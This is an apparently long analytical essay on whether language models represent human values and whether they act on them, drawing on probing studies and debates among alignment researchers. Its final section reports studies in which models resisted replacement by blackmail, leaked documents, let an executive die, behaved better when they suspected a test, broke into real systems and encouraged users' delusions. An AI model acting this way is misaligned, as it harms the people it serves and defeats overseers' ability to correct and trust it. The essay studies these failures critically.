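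The choice between the remaining goals depends on the training data. In principle this needn't take much data, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one feature from a million if each answer rules out half of those remaining. But the answers come from raters, who make mistakes. Suppose raters label 1,000 examples and get 1% of them wrong in ways the AI can predict, for instance because they fall for flattery. "What raters approve" fits all 1,000 labels, while "human values" fits 990 and needs about 81 more bits to record which ten are mistakes. "Human values" then takes 101 bits in total, compared with 20 for "what raters approve", so the data overwhelmingly favour the wrong goal. One of Barnett's critics made the same point without the numbers, warning that an AI trained this way would learn what looks happy to people instead of what happiness is.

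This is a good reason to worry about rewards that depend on human approval, but the calculation rests on uncertain assumptions. Nobody knows whether neural networks favour goals according to their description length. Many of the raters' mistakes are random, so no AI could predict them, and they would give "what raters approve" no advantage. The calculation also assumes that human values are a single feature of a model, which may be false. Researchers have since tested what models know about morality, which bears on this last assumption.

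One defender of the pessimists raised a simpler objection to celebrating a short description, which is that "Dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the AI that makes it. This does make the model much more useful than the stranger, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to follow the model's advice.

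### Does GPT-4 only predict what people prefer?

Alex Turner, who had helped develop shard theory, questioned the distinction that Yudkowsky's reply relied on. Yudkowsky seemed to think that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. Turner asked what anyone had observed that would be more likely if this claim were true than if it were false.

Turner argued that although pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, we can infer little from this about how the trained model works inside. He suspected that calling the formula used in training a "predictive" loss function had partly misled researchers. He thought it quite possible that training a model to flatter people less changes what motivates it.

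One commenter tried to answer with the example of someone asking a model for the recipe for a dangerous chemical. The reply will begin with either "Sorry" or "Here", and that first word largely determines the rest. Whatever makes the model refuse therefore has to operate within a single pass through the network, in which the model also has to understand the question. A person might wonder who is asking, weigh the consequences, start to answer and then reconsider. The commenter doubted that a process so much simpler should be called motivation. That doubt was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is weaker for later models, which can write pages of private reasoning before they answer.

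Another commenter, who sided with the pessimists on the history, conceded most of Turner's point. The commenter wrote that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the question had always been whether a powerful AI would care robustly, meaning that it would keep caring in new situations and under much more pressure, and would not care more about other things. The commenter would become more hopeful if developers could build a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters to catch the attempts.

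It is better to test whether a cleverly worded request can switch off GPT-4's apparent caring than to ask what the model "really" wants. A disposition that can be switched off that way isn't caring, whatever is going on inside the model. Turner's challenge counts against anyone who is confident that models merely predict, but it doesn't support the opposite view, because good answers to moral questions hardly favour either view.

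### The optimistic case in 2026

An essay from 2026 restates the optimistic case more boldly. It argues that ten years earlier nobody could convey to a computer what their words meant or what they valued, and that now anyone can. The essay contrasts language models with older game-playing programs, one of which learned to lure its opponent off a cliff repeatedly because each fall earned it enough points for an extra life. When a child asks how to find the farm where the family dog went to live, a language model works out what has happened and tells the child to ask their parents.

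The essay's main evidence is two training methods from 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on examples of people following instructions well. Raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Anthropic then had a model generate its own training examples from a short list of principles in plain English. This is close to what Barnett had in mind, since the model's own understanding of the principles helps train it.

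The first result supports both sides. A little fine-tuning got a small model to do what people wanted, as the 20-bit example would suggest. But GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and surely knew more about people, was less useful to them until someone trained it to help. Knowledge made the helpful behaviour easy to produce, but training was still needed to produce it.

The essay calls alignment tractable but not solved. Users can still trick models into abandoning their values, and models sometimes abandon them on their own. Models have also faced an easy version of the problem, because a model without lasting memory only needs to keep its values until the conversation ends. These caveats are sensible, but the essay is less convincing when it says that most earlier thinking about AI risk assumed nobody could convey human values to a machine, since in 2013 Bensinger had already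 described a genie that understood them perfectly.

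## Do models think in human concepts or only predict them? (2024–2026)

Pessimists mostly agree that a powerful AI would know what people value. But one of their arguments relies on a version of the representation claim, that an AI may think in concepts so unlike ours that human values have no simple counterpart among them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky, addressed this argument in June 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He looked for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make him agree with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

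According to this hypothesis, very different minds that study the same world will form much the same concepts. For example, anyone who wants to predict where to find shade, fruit or firewood will do better with a concept of trees, so a learner that had never met a human might form one too. If the hypothesis is true, Wentworth writes, most human concepts have a faithful translation into the AI's own concepts that isn't very long.

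If it is badly false, Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom is reasonable, because even a well-meaning AI could be fatal if it had the wrong concepts. An AI that wanted to follow instructions couldn't, because it would have no accurate concept of what the words meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would care about its own category of "humans", and might replace people with something that took fewer resources to maintain but that nobody else would call human. Wentworth admits that this is simplified, and that the more realistic worry is that a translation between human concepts and the AI's exists but is very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is right at about 10–20%.

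### Electrons, actions and effort

Wentworth based his guess on a 2022 list of dangers in which Yudkowsky called the AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In a much milder reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less resemblance for concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them. One reader noticed how much this differed from the 2022 list, but couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or was just being more careful.

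Yudkowsky's example was the concept "easy to understand". Whether a textbook is easy depends on the reader's memory, schooling and patience as well as on its text. He suggested that an AI might have no such concept, because it has nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or only by whether it can predict them. He wasn't committed to the example, and thought the concept might be general enough for an AI to have it.

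He was more definite that human values are heavily reflective. A commenter supported this by noting that much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free of pain, and that people want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wanted less blue in the universe would hardly need to think about itself. On this view, a category's boundary can depend on how the speaker's mind works. This goes further than Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on unnatural categories, where the boundary of "poison" depended on what the speaker valued.

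Several readers doubted that this makes values hard to learn. A ten-year-old who calls a book easy means that it is easy for them, and an outsider can learn what ten-year-olds find easy by studying them. One reader expected to be able to learn what an alien species found easy, or ethical, without using any of the mental machinery people use to examine themselves. Yudkowsky had argued in 2009 that an AI could model people without resembling them, so he seems to have little reason to disagree.

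The disagreement makes more sense if we distinguish working concepts, which a system uses in its own thinking, from concepts it only attributes to people when predicting them. A historian of astrology can predict which couples an astrologer would call compatible without believing that star signs affect compatibility. If "easy to understand" is reflective, an AI may lack it as a working concept and still attribute it to people accurately.

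Wentworth argued roughly this when he answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later. He thought an AI obviously wouldn't use the concept "easy to understand" as a person does, but wondered why that would matter. He suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. People could then rely on it for alignment, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it or use it as humans do. He added that the first things he wants from a powerful AI are science and engineering, which shouldn't require many reflective concepts.

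Wentworth had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective. Yudkowsky describes it by asking how an AI that knew it was prone to errors would want an AI it was building to behave. This description refers repeatedly to the AI's own mind, but the behaviour might be simple to describe without doing so, just as "whatever my doctor would tell herself to eat" might mean vegetables.

Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about a separate concern. Even if a fairly short translation of human values existed inside an AI, he doubted that machine learning could reliably make the AI pursue those values, or any other goal its builders chose. Wentworth replied that they hardly disagreed about this, because he didn't expect ordinary training to do it either. So even in the exchange where representation matters most, Yudkowsky gave more weight to a problem that perfect representation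 wouldn't solve.

### Why a predictor needs a model of values

Another commenter used the idea of reflective concepts to argue against Yudkowsky's conclusion. Human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people, so a system that predicts behaviour has to model what goes on inside them. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to do this. If a woman's flight is cancelled, anyone who knows she is on her way to her sister's wedding can reasonably guess that she will look for a train. The commenter therefore expected an AI that predicts people to represent their values fairly explicitly.

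The same commenter expected, with less confidence, that the AI would also represent what people would come to value after some reflection. The commenter had been able to guess some of what a young cousin, then still growing up, would later care about. The commenter added that none of this gave much reason to think the AI would share the values it represented.

What people say they value is often very different from what they pursue, as someone objected, so a good predictor needs to know both. For example, a man who says he values fitness but never exercises may still buy a gym membership every January. Knowing the ideal that someone is trying and failing to describe also helps predict what they will say, much as a teacher who knows the right answer to a problem can better predict her students' mistakes.

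Another argument is that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't understand our physics books either. It would have to rebuild science through slow experiments, and it would be bad at manipulating people, whereas an AI that understood our books would probably understand our values too. This argument is strong against the 2022 picture of a completely alien mind, but weaker against Yudkowsky's later position that an AI could share our concept of an electron and still lack our concept of fairness. To manipulate people, an AI would need some grasp of fairness as they understand it now, but not as they would understand it after long reflection.

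### Does a model know what people find hard?

Researchers have since tested something very close to Yudkowsky's example. A language model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total matches a property they want to measure, such as how difficult a question is. They then check whether the formula also works on questions that weren't used to choose the weights.

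Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used probes to read problem difficulty from the internal states of 60 models. For questions from American school mathematics competitions, they based difficulty on how well human contestants had done. The best probe's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another probe reached 0.81 on programming competitions. On a third set of questions, where difficulty was based on how well language models had done, the best probe reached only 0.58. But the questions were different, so the gap might be due to them rather than to whether difficulty was based on human or model performance.

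Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by measuring both kinds of difficulty on the same competition questions. They had each model attempt every question several times and recorded how often it succeeded. The table again gives correlations between the probe's ranking and the true ranking.

| Model | How hard people find the question | How often the model itself succeeds |
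|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The models' activations contain a good measure of what students find hard, which is distinct from what is hard for the models. A probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on a model's own record predicted that model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The two kinds of difficulty also diverged as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. This is roughly what Wentworth expected, since the models represent what is hard for humans even though their own pattern of success is different.

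The human scores are less impressive than they look, because a formula that uses only which words appear in the question scores 0.72 to 0.74. The models' own scores may be lower partly because they are harder to measure. GPT-OSS attempted each question only five times, and it got more questions right when it reasoned for longer, which left fewer failures for training the probe.

Yudkowsky's remark about effort has held up less well. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text can vary. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which neuroscientists gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. The longer a problem took people, the more text the models wrote. Simple arithmetic took the least time and text, and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids took the most. Lugoloobi and colleagues found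 that GPT-OSS also wrote more on questions that people find hard, even when it could reliably solve them.

So a reasoning model has something like effort, and it tracks human effort surprisingly well. That doesn't establish that the model has a concept of effort, since a kettle also takes longer to boil more water and has no concepts. Lugoloobi and Russell provide slightly better evidence that a model uses human difficulty in its own work. They shifted a small mathematics model's activations towards "easy" while it was solving problems, and its answers became shorter, more accurate and more likely to include computer code. But they did this mainly with one small model. Without the shift, it sometimes repeated a single word until it ran out of space, so the shift may have helped mostly by preventing that.

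### How well do models predict norms?

Social norms are closer to human values than mathematical difficulty is. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the scenarios, from 0 to 9. Then they asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of each scenario.

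GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and explained 89% of the variation in the human averages. GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than any of the 555 people. Three newer models did nearly as well. Even when Strimling and colleagues rounded the estimates to whole numbers, like the ratings people gave, Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the average than 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 was closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 was closer than 96.0%.

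The models had an easier task than the people, so this result doesn't show that they understand norms better than almost all Americans. The researchers asked the models to guess the average rating but asked the people for their own ratings. Suppose three people rate dancing on a bus at 2, 5 and 8, and all of them know that the average is 5. A model that guesses 5 is closer to the average than two of them, even though they would also have answered 5 if asked for the average. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. This is probably partly right, but nobody has yet asked people to guess the average to find out how much the difference in tasks matters.

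The models also tended to make the same mistakes. People rated mumbling at the movies 4.0, while GPT-4.5 predicted 1.3 and the other three models were also at least two points too low. This is probably because mumbling is usually rude, but in a cinema it is better than talking out loud. Three of the four models rated reading in church too low, perhaps because they interpreted it as reading a novel instead of a hymn book. Strimling and colleagues suggest that some things people learn by being there may not be learnable from text alone. But the scenarios were only a few words long, so some of the errors may come from interpreting the scene differently. Some errors were also not shared by the other models. GPT-4.5 was 4.7 points too low on waving to a friend in one's own room, while the other three were within about a point.

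These results are strong evidence against the representation claim for everyday American norms. A system with no body and no childhood can state these norms about as well as a member of the culture, and can probably guess the average better than most members.

### What happens when people disagree?

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied personal dilemmas on which people may disagree, taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. To make it harder for models to recall the original threads, they had a model reword the posts and discarded any it still recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared how often the model and the people called the behaviour acceptable.

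The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points, the gap there would be if 90% of people answered "acceptable" but the model did so only 65% of the time. Models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but on dilemmas where people split almost evenly, the gap for OpenAI's models grew to about 34 points. A model 34 points from an even split gives the same verdict about 84% of the time, and that verdict was usually "acceptable".

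Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. Nine of the ten groups were the same for both, so the models were mostly repeating the most common human values.

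In the main test, models gave their own judgments rather than predicting other people's, so this result doesn't necessarily mean they fail to understand moral disagreement. An expert on American politics who is asked a hundred times how she would vote will give the same answer each time, even if she knows the country is evenly split. The test does show that sampling a model's own verdicts is a bad way to find out how people are divided. In some runs, Russo and colleagues did ask models to answer as forum members of a given age and sex, and this did no better than asking the best models directly. That is a little more worrying, although age and sex are weak predictors of what someone thinks of a stranger's family quarrel.

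Giving models samples of the values that people typically mention on each topic improved their match with human judgements by 64.3%. So models can produce a more human spread of opinion when someone gives them human values to reason from. The experiment doesn't show whether they could have come up with those values themselves.

This matters for any plan to use a model's judgement as a stand-in for human values. One model's verdict is enough when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about stealing from a toddler. But its verdict on a contested question leaves out the views of a large share of people, even if the model can predict those views.

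### Moral directions in activations

A model could give all these answers by matching patterns of words, without anything inside it that corresponds to fairness or care. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside seven pretrained models and a fine-tuned version of each. They used moral foundations theory, which divides human moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

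To find a direction for care, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios in which someone violates care, plus scenarios about other foundations or about mere breaches of convention, and recorded its activations. They then subtracted one average from the other:

v = (average activations for care) − (average activations for the comparison scenarios)

The result, v, points from the comparison scenarios towards care. A new text's score is how far its activations lie along v. Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without showing the models the labels. If v reflects what people mean by care, the posts they labelled as care should score higher.

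In all seven pretrained models, the directions for all five foundations separated the labelled posts from comparison posts, though often weakly. The two groups' scores differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a labelled post would outscore a comparison post about 55% of the time at the bottom of that range and about 69% at the top, compared with 50% by chance. These are the best results from any layer of each network, so they slightly overstate the separation.

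The directions existed before fine-tuning, which made care stand out more in one Llama model and made all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model. This is good evidence that models learn distinctions between human moral concerns from learning to predict text alone, as one would expect if predicting people requires representing what they value.

The argument that a world model lets us specify human values in few bits assumed that they might be a single feature, but they seem to be several. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty, in three small pretrained models. The directions were mostly distinct, about 75 degrees apart on average, where 90 degrees would mean that they had nothing in common. For probes of unrelated non-moral concepts, the angle was about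 89 degrees. So the moral directions share something, but they aren't all one general feature for whether a text is about morality. At 20 bits each, naming six features would still take only about 120 bits, plus some information about how to weigh them.

Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. We can't conclude much from this test. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance. Each probe also learned 2,049 weights from just 64 sentences, which another language model had written.

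### A readable direction may not be in use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has little influence on what the model does. Similarly, a linguist can often tell from a man's accent that he grew up in Glasgow, even if he isn't thinking about Glasgow when he decides what to have for lunch. Finding a direction for care shows that the activations contain information about care. That is enough for a test of the representation claim, but it doesn't show that care is one of the model's working concepts.

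Yu and colleagues then added multiples of v to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted in proportion to the multiple added. For example, adding more of the loyalty direction made the model rate loyalty as more important. Adding these directions also changed its answers about politics and more general values. The directions can therefore affect what a model says, which a probe alone couldn't show.

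This doesn't yet show that a model relies on them when nobody is intervening. A doctor can make a patient's leg kick by tapping below the knee, but people don't walk that way. The answers were also to a questionnaire, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with more "care" in its activations would treat anyone better.

Even if a model always relied on the direction for care, it might be using it only to keep track of other people, just as a model writing the story of Linda's job reference has to represent what she wants without necessarily caring whether she gets it. The same direction could serve a model that cared, a model that only predicted caring people, or a model that used the knowledge to seem trustworthy. Probing results like these are therefore strong evidence against the representation claim but almost no evidence for or against the motivation claim.

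### What models learn without a body

Yudkowsky expected an AI's concepts of actions to differ from ours more than its concepts of electrons, and its reflective concepts to differ most. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) roughly tested part of this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four language models rate about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how exciting or calming people find a word, had no direct link to the senses or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower by moving their torso.

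Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well.

| Model | Not tied to senses or movement (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
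| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, which fits Yudkowsky's guess about actions. They did best on the scales that include emotion, although human feelings depend on human minds at least as much as smelling a flower does. If human values are mostly about how people feel, this is encouraging. Text seems to teach models more about feelings than about what it is like to move one's body, probably because people write about feelings more often.

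The models trained on images as well as text also agreed more with people about the visual aspects of words. This suggests that the models' differences from people came more from missing data, which developers can supply, than from lacking a human brain. These models are now old, and each company's newer model did better than its older one.

At least some of the instructions asked how "human beings" would rate a word, so the models were predicting people's ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) came closer to testing the concepts models themselves use. It compared what models say about a concept when asked directly with what they bring up on their own. In one experiment, 21 models listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", a task psychologists had earlier given to people. The researchers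 sorted the answers by whether they concerned the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, or only associations between words, and compared how often each type came up for each noun.

The best model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at only 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models mentioned feelings and inner states much less than people did and gave many more associated words. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Bigger models were no better, and models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

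Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and social life. This time the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and bigger models did better. So models predict fairly well how much emotion people connect with a word, but emotion doesn't come up in their open-ended answers as it does in people's.

This is the best evidence so far that models' working concepts differ from ours, and it gives some support to Yudkowsky's milder position, but it isn't conclusive. The figures for people compare the averages of two groups, and one person's list would match the average less well. The nouns in the first experiment were translated from German, though the second experiment didn't have this problem and its results were similar. More importantly, developers train models to answer like helpful assistants, so a model asked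 about "justice" may produce something like a dictionary entry instead of the concepts it thinks with.

If the difference is real, it could cause trouble even in a model that predicts people well. Suppose a hospital asks a model to make its letters to patients less distressing. A model that treats distress mainly as a word that goes with "alarm" and "anxiety" might remove those words but leave in the sentence "Nobody can answer questions until Monday." It would probably do better if asked to predict how each sentence would make a frightened patient feel, because it would then have to use what it has learned about people.

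## Models that state a norm and break it (2025–2026)

If a model knows what people value but doesn't care about it, we would expect it to sometimes act against what it knows. Since 2025, researchers have recorded many cases of language models doing so. Some models have called blackmail unethical and then attempted it. Others can explain how to talk to someone who is losing touch with reality but have encouraged delusions anyway.

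Indifference would explain this behaviour, but so would several other things. For each explanation, a different change ought to make the model behave better.

| Why the model broke the norm | What should make it behave better |
|---|---|
| Indifference: it doesn't care about the people the norm protects | Knowing that someone is watching and could punish it |
| A stronger aim: it cares somewhat, but wants something else more | Removing the conflict with the other aim |
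| A role: it is acting out a character who would break the norm | A different character or a less dramatic scene |
| Weak attention: it knows the norm but doesn't apply it to the case | A reminder at the right moment |
| A false belief: it thinks nobody real will suffer | Convincing it that the harm is real |

Several of these can be true at once, and indifference is hard to tell from a concern that loses to every other aim.

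### Stated values and chosen advice

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared ten language models' stated values with the advice they pick. They gave each model a standard questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people and asked the model how well each one described it. The answers gave a score for each of ten values, such as benevolence, security, tradition and power. The team also took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write possible actions, each meant to express one of the ten values. This produced 15,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The more often a model picked the options written for a value, the higher it scored on that value. The team also paid 55 Americans to fill in the questionnaire and answer about 110 of the questions, and kept the results of the 47 who passed attention checks.

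The lists of stated and chosen values correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in each list, that difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

Huang and colleagues call the mismatch a gap between knowledge and action, but the models only chose which advice to give, and their choices had no consequences. In one question, a parent complains that the other parent is taking their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house, where there will be a bouncy castle, without discussing it first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting, focus on how much fun the child will have, or appeal to family traditions. Someone who values tradition highly could still think the meeting was the best idea.

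Other results suggest that the options influenced the choices more than anyone's values did. The ten models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. The people differed widely from one another, but their average also correlated with the models' average at 0.99. So models and people departed from the questionnaire in much the same way, as one would expect if some values are easier to turn into sensible advice than others.

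In a second experiment, four of the models had to pick the option that best expressed a given value, and they were right 88.7% of the time. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, they did slightly worse. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on values the models recognise. But an ambitious person also wants other things, so a model imitating one well wouldn't choose the most ambitious option every time. Neither experiment is much evidence of indifference.

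### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment came closer to testing conduct. Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies access to email at invented firms and let them send messages without approval. Each model learned that the firm planned to replace it or had adopted a goal that conflicted with the model's own. In the best-known scenario, the model also learned that the executive responsible was having an affair.

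According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. In the most extreme scenario, most of them cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Some models' reasoning included an acknowledgement that what they were doing was wrong. In Grok 3 Beta's reasoning, using the affair for blackmail was described as "risky and unethical", then recommended as perhaps the most effective way to delay the shutdown.

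Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, quotes the researchers' warning that they forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace usually offers other options. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cause such harm in an ordinary job. They are still good evidence that knowing a norm didn't ensure that these models kept it.

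Models sometimes blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have the same goals, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical, which makes survival the obvious candidate for a stronger aim. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such remarks affect the decision. They took reasoning that had ended in blackmail from four models, cut it off before a chosen sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

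So the remarks about survival were probably rationalisations. Survival could still have been a motive, because the model could still read the emails about the shutdown. A goal that people assign to a model can also be the stronger aim. In an experiment with a Qwen model, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that blackmail became more common when the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) gave the model the goal of putting results above ethics.

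Weak attention to the norm explains part of the behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers added explicit orders not to endanger anyone or use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% of runs. Macar and colleagues tried inserting doubts, ethical considerations and alternatives into the model's reasoning. Sentences the researchers wrote had little effect, but sentences the model had produced at the same point in another attempt worked much better and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If the norm had no influence on the model, there would be no reason for ethical considerations to change its behaviour. But weak attention can't be the whole explanation, because the model still used the affair as leverage in more than a third of runs after an explicit order not to.

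In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated why the company's models had behaved this way. They favour the explanation that the models were playing a role, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in science fiction would. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, so it had taught them little about how to behave when working alone with someone's email. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about how Claude should behave, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

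They got a more surprising result by training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model's average rate of misconduct in three tests, including the blackmail scenario, fell from 22% to about 1%, although it never faced a temptation itself in the training conversations. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations had lowered the rate only to 15%. This is hard to explain if the model had a fixed indifference that moral discussion couldn't change. It fits better with a model whose moral knowledge had never been connected to this kind of work, although low rates on three tests don't establish that the connection holds elsewhere.

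### Did the models think it was real?

When researchers had Claude judge whether the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged a test. If models turned to blackmail because they took the scenario for fiction, with no victim to care about, we would expect more blackmail in the runs judged a test. The result is consistent with a model that is indifferent to the victim and behaves well when it thinks it is being watched. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion Claude reached, so something else in its reasoning could have produced both the conclusion and the conduct.

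In the experiment with the Qwen model, the researchers did control what the model believed about whether the company was real. They had trained it to accept whatever a marked part of the prompt presented as fact, and they used that part to say that the company was real. The model then chose blackmail in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the statement. When the statement was elsewhere in the prompt, the counts were 13 and 20. None of these differences is clear, so a false belief probably wasn't the main reason for this model's behaviour.

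A model's own account of what it believes is also unreliable, as Anthropic discovered in 2026. During security exercises that a partner had described to the models as simulations, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In July Anthropic explained this as a mistake by the models, because they kept writing that their targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what they wrote. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real and kept explaining it away. When investigators showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies mostly recognised that the surroundings were real. Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but didn't clearly change what it did until a message told it outright that the target was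 real. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush may sincerely believe that a deer is in there, but he would look first if he cared enough about not shooting people. Mythos 5's belief may have been just as sincere, but it still reflects a lack of concern. That lack wasn't total, since the plain statement did stop the attack it had planned.

### Encouraging a delusion

*AI-Induced Psychosis*, a 2025 page of the supplement to a book by the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares, collects news reports about people who became delusional while talking to chatbots. In one case, ChatGPT convinced a woman who had been managing her schizophrenia that she didn't have it and should stop taking her medication, and she went into crisis. Yet as *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* points out, ChatGPT seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication and get regular sleep.

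*AI-Induced Psychosis* concludes that the AI knows better and just doesn't care. It asks readers to imagine John, who agrees that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, but tells friends in that condition that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe. It argues that nobody should give John a great deal of power, whatever his reasons. That is right, even if John has helped thousands of other people. But his reasons matter for judging whether he is indifferent to his friends and whether he could learn to treat them better.

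Long conversations seem to be part of the problem. One man came out of his delusion partly because he consulted a second chatbot, which did not have the earlier conversation and quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. Journalists then found that the second chatbot could behave the same way as the first. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who had suffered such harm, and had other models write the next reply. When the user was thinking of suicide, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added.

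Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, came closest to separating knowledge from conduct. They simulated conversations between six models and people whose distress gradually worsened, in one version with delusions and in another without. When asked, every model recognised the distress about equally well in both versions. But during the crisis, OLMo-3-7B, a small model, directed the person towards help in 37.2% of its replies in the version without delusions and 8.3% in the version with them.

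OLMo's failure to recognize delusions may explain much of this, since it missed 80% of the delusional messages when asked to look for them. That doesn't explain Qwen3-30B's behavior well, because it was good at spotting delusions and still went along with them in more than half of its replies. Asking the weaker models to check for delusions didn't clearly help by itself, but they agreed with delusions less often when they also had to write themselves a recommendation on how to reply. Aquilina and colleagues infer that the models can respond well but that a delusion doesn't prompt them to do so. They suspect that each time a model accepts the user's story, objecting later becomes harder.

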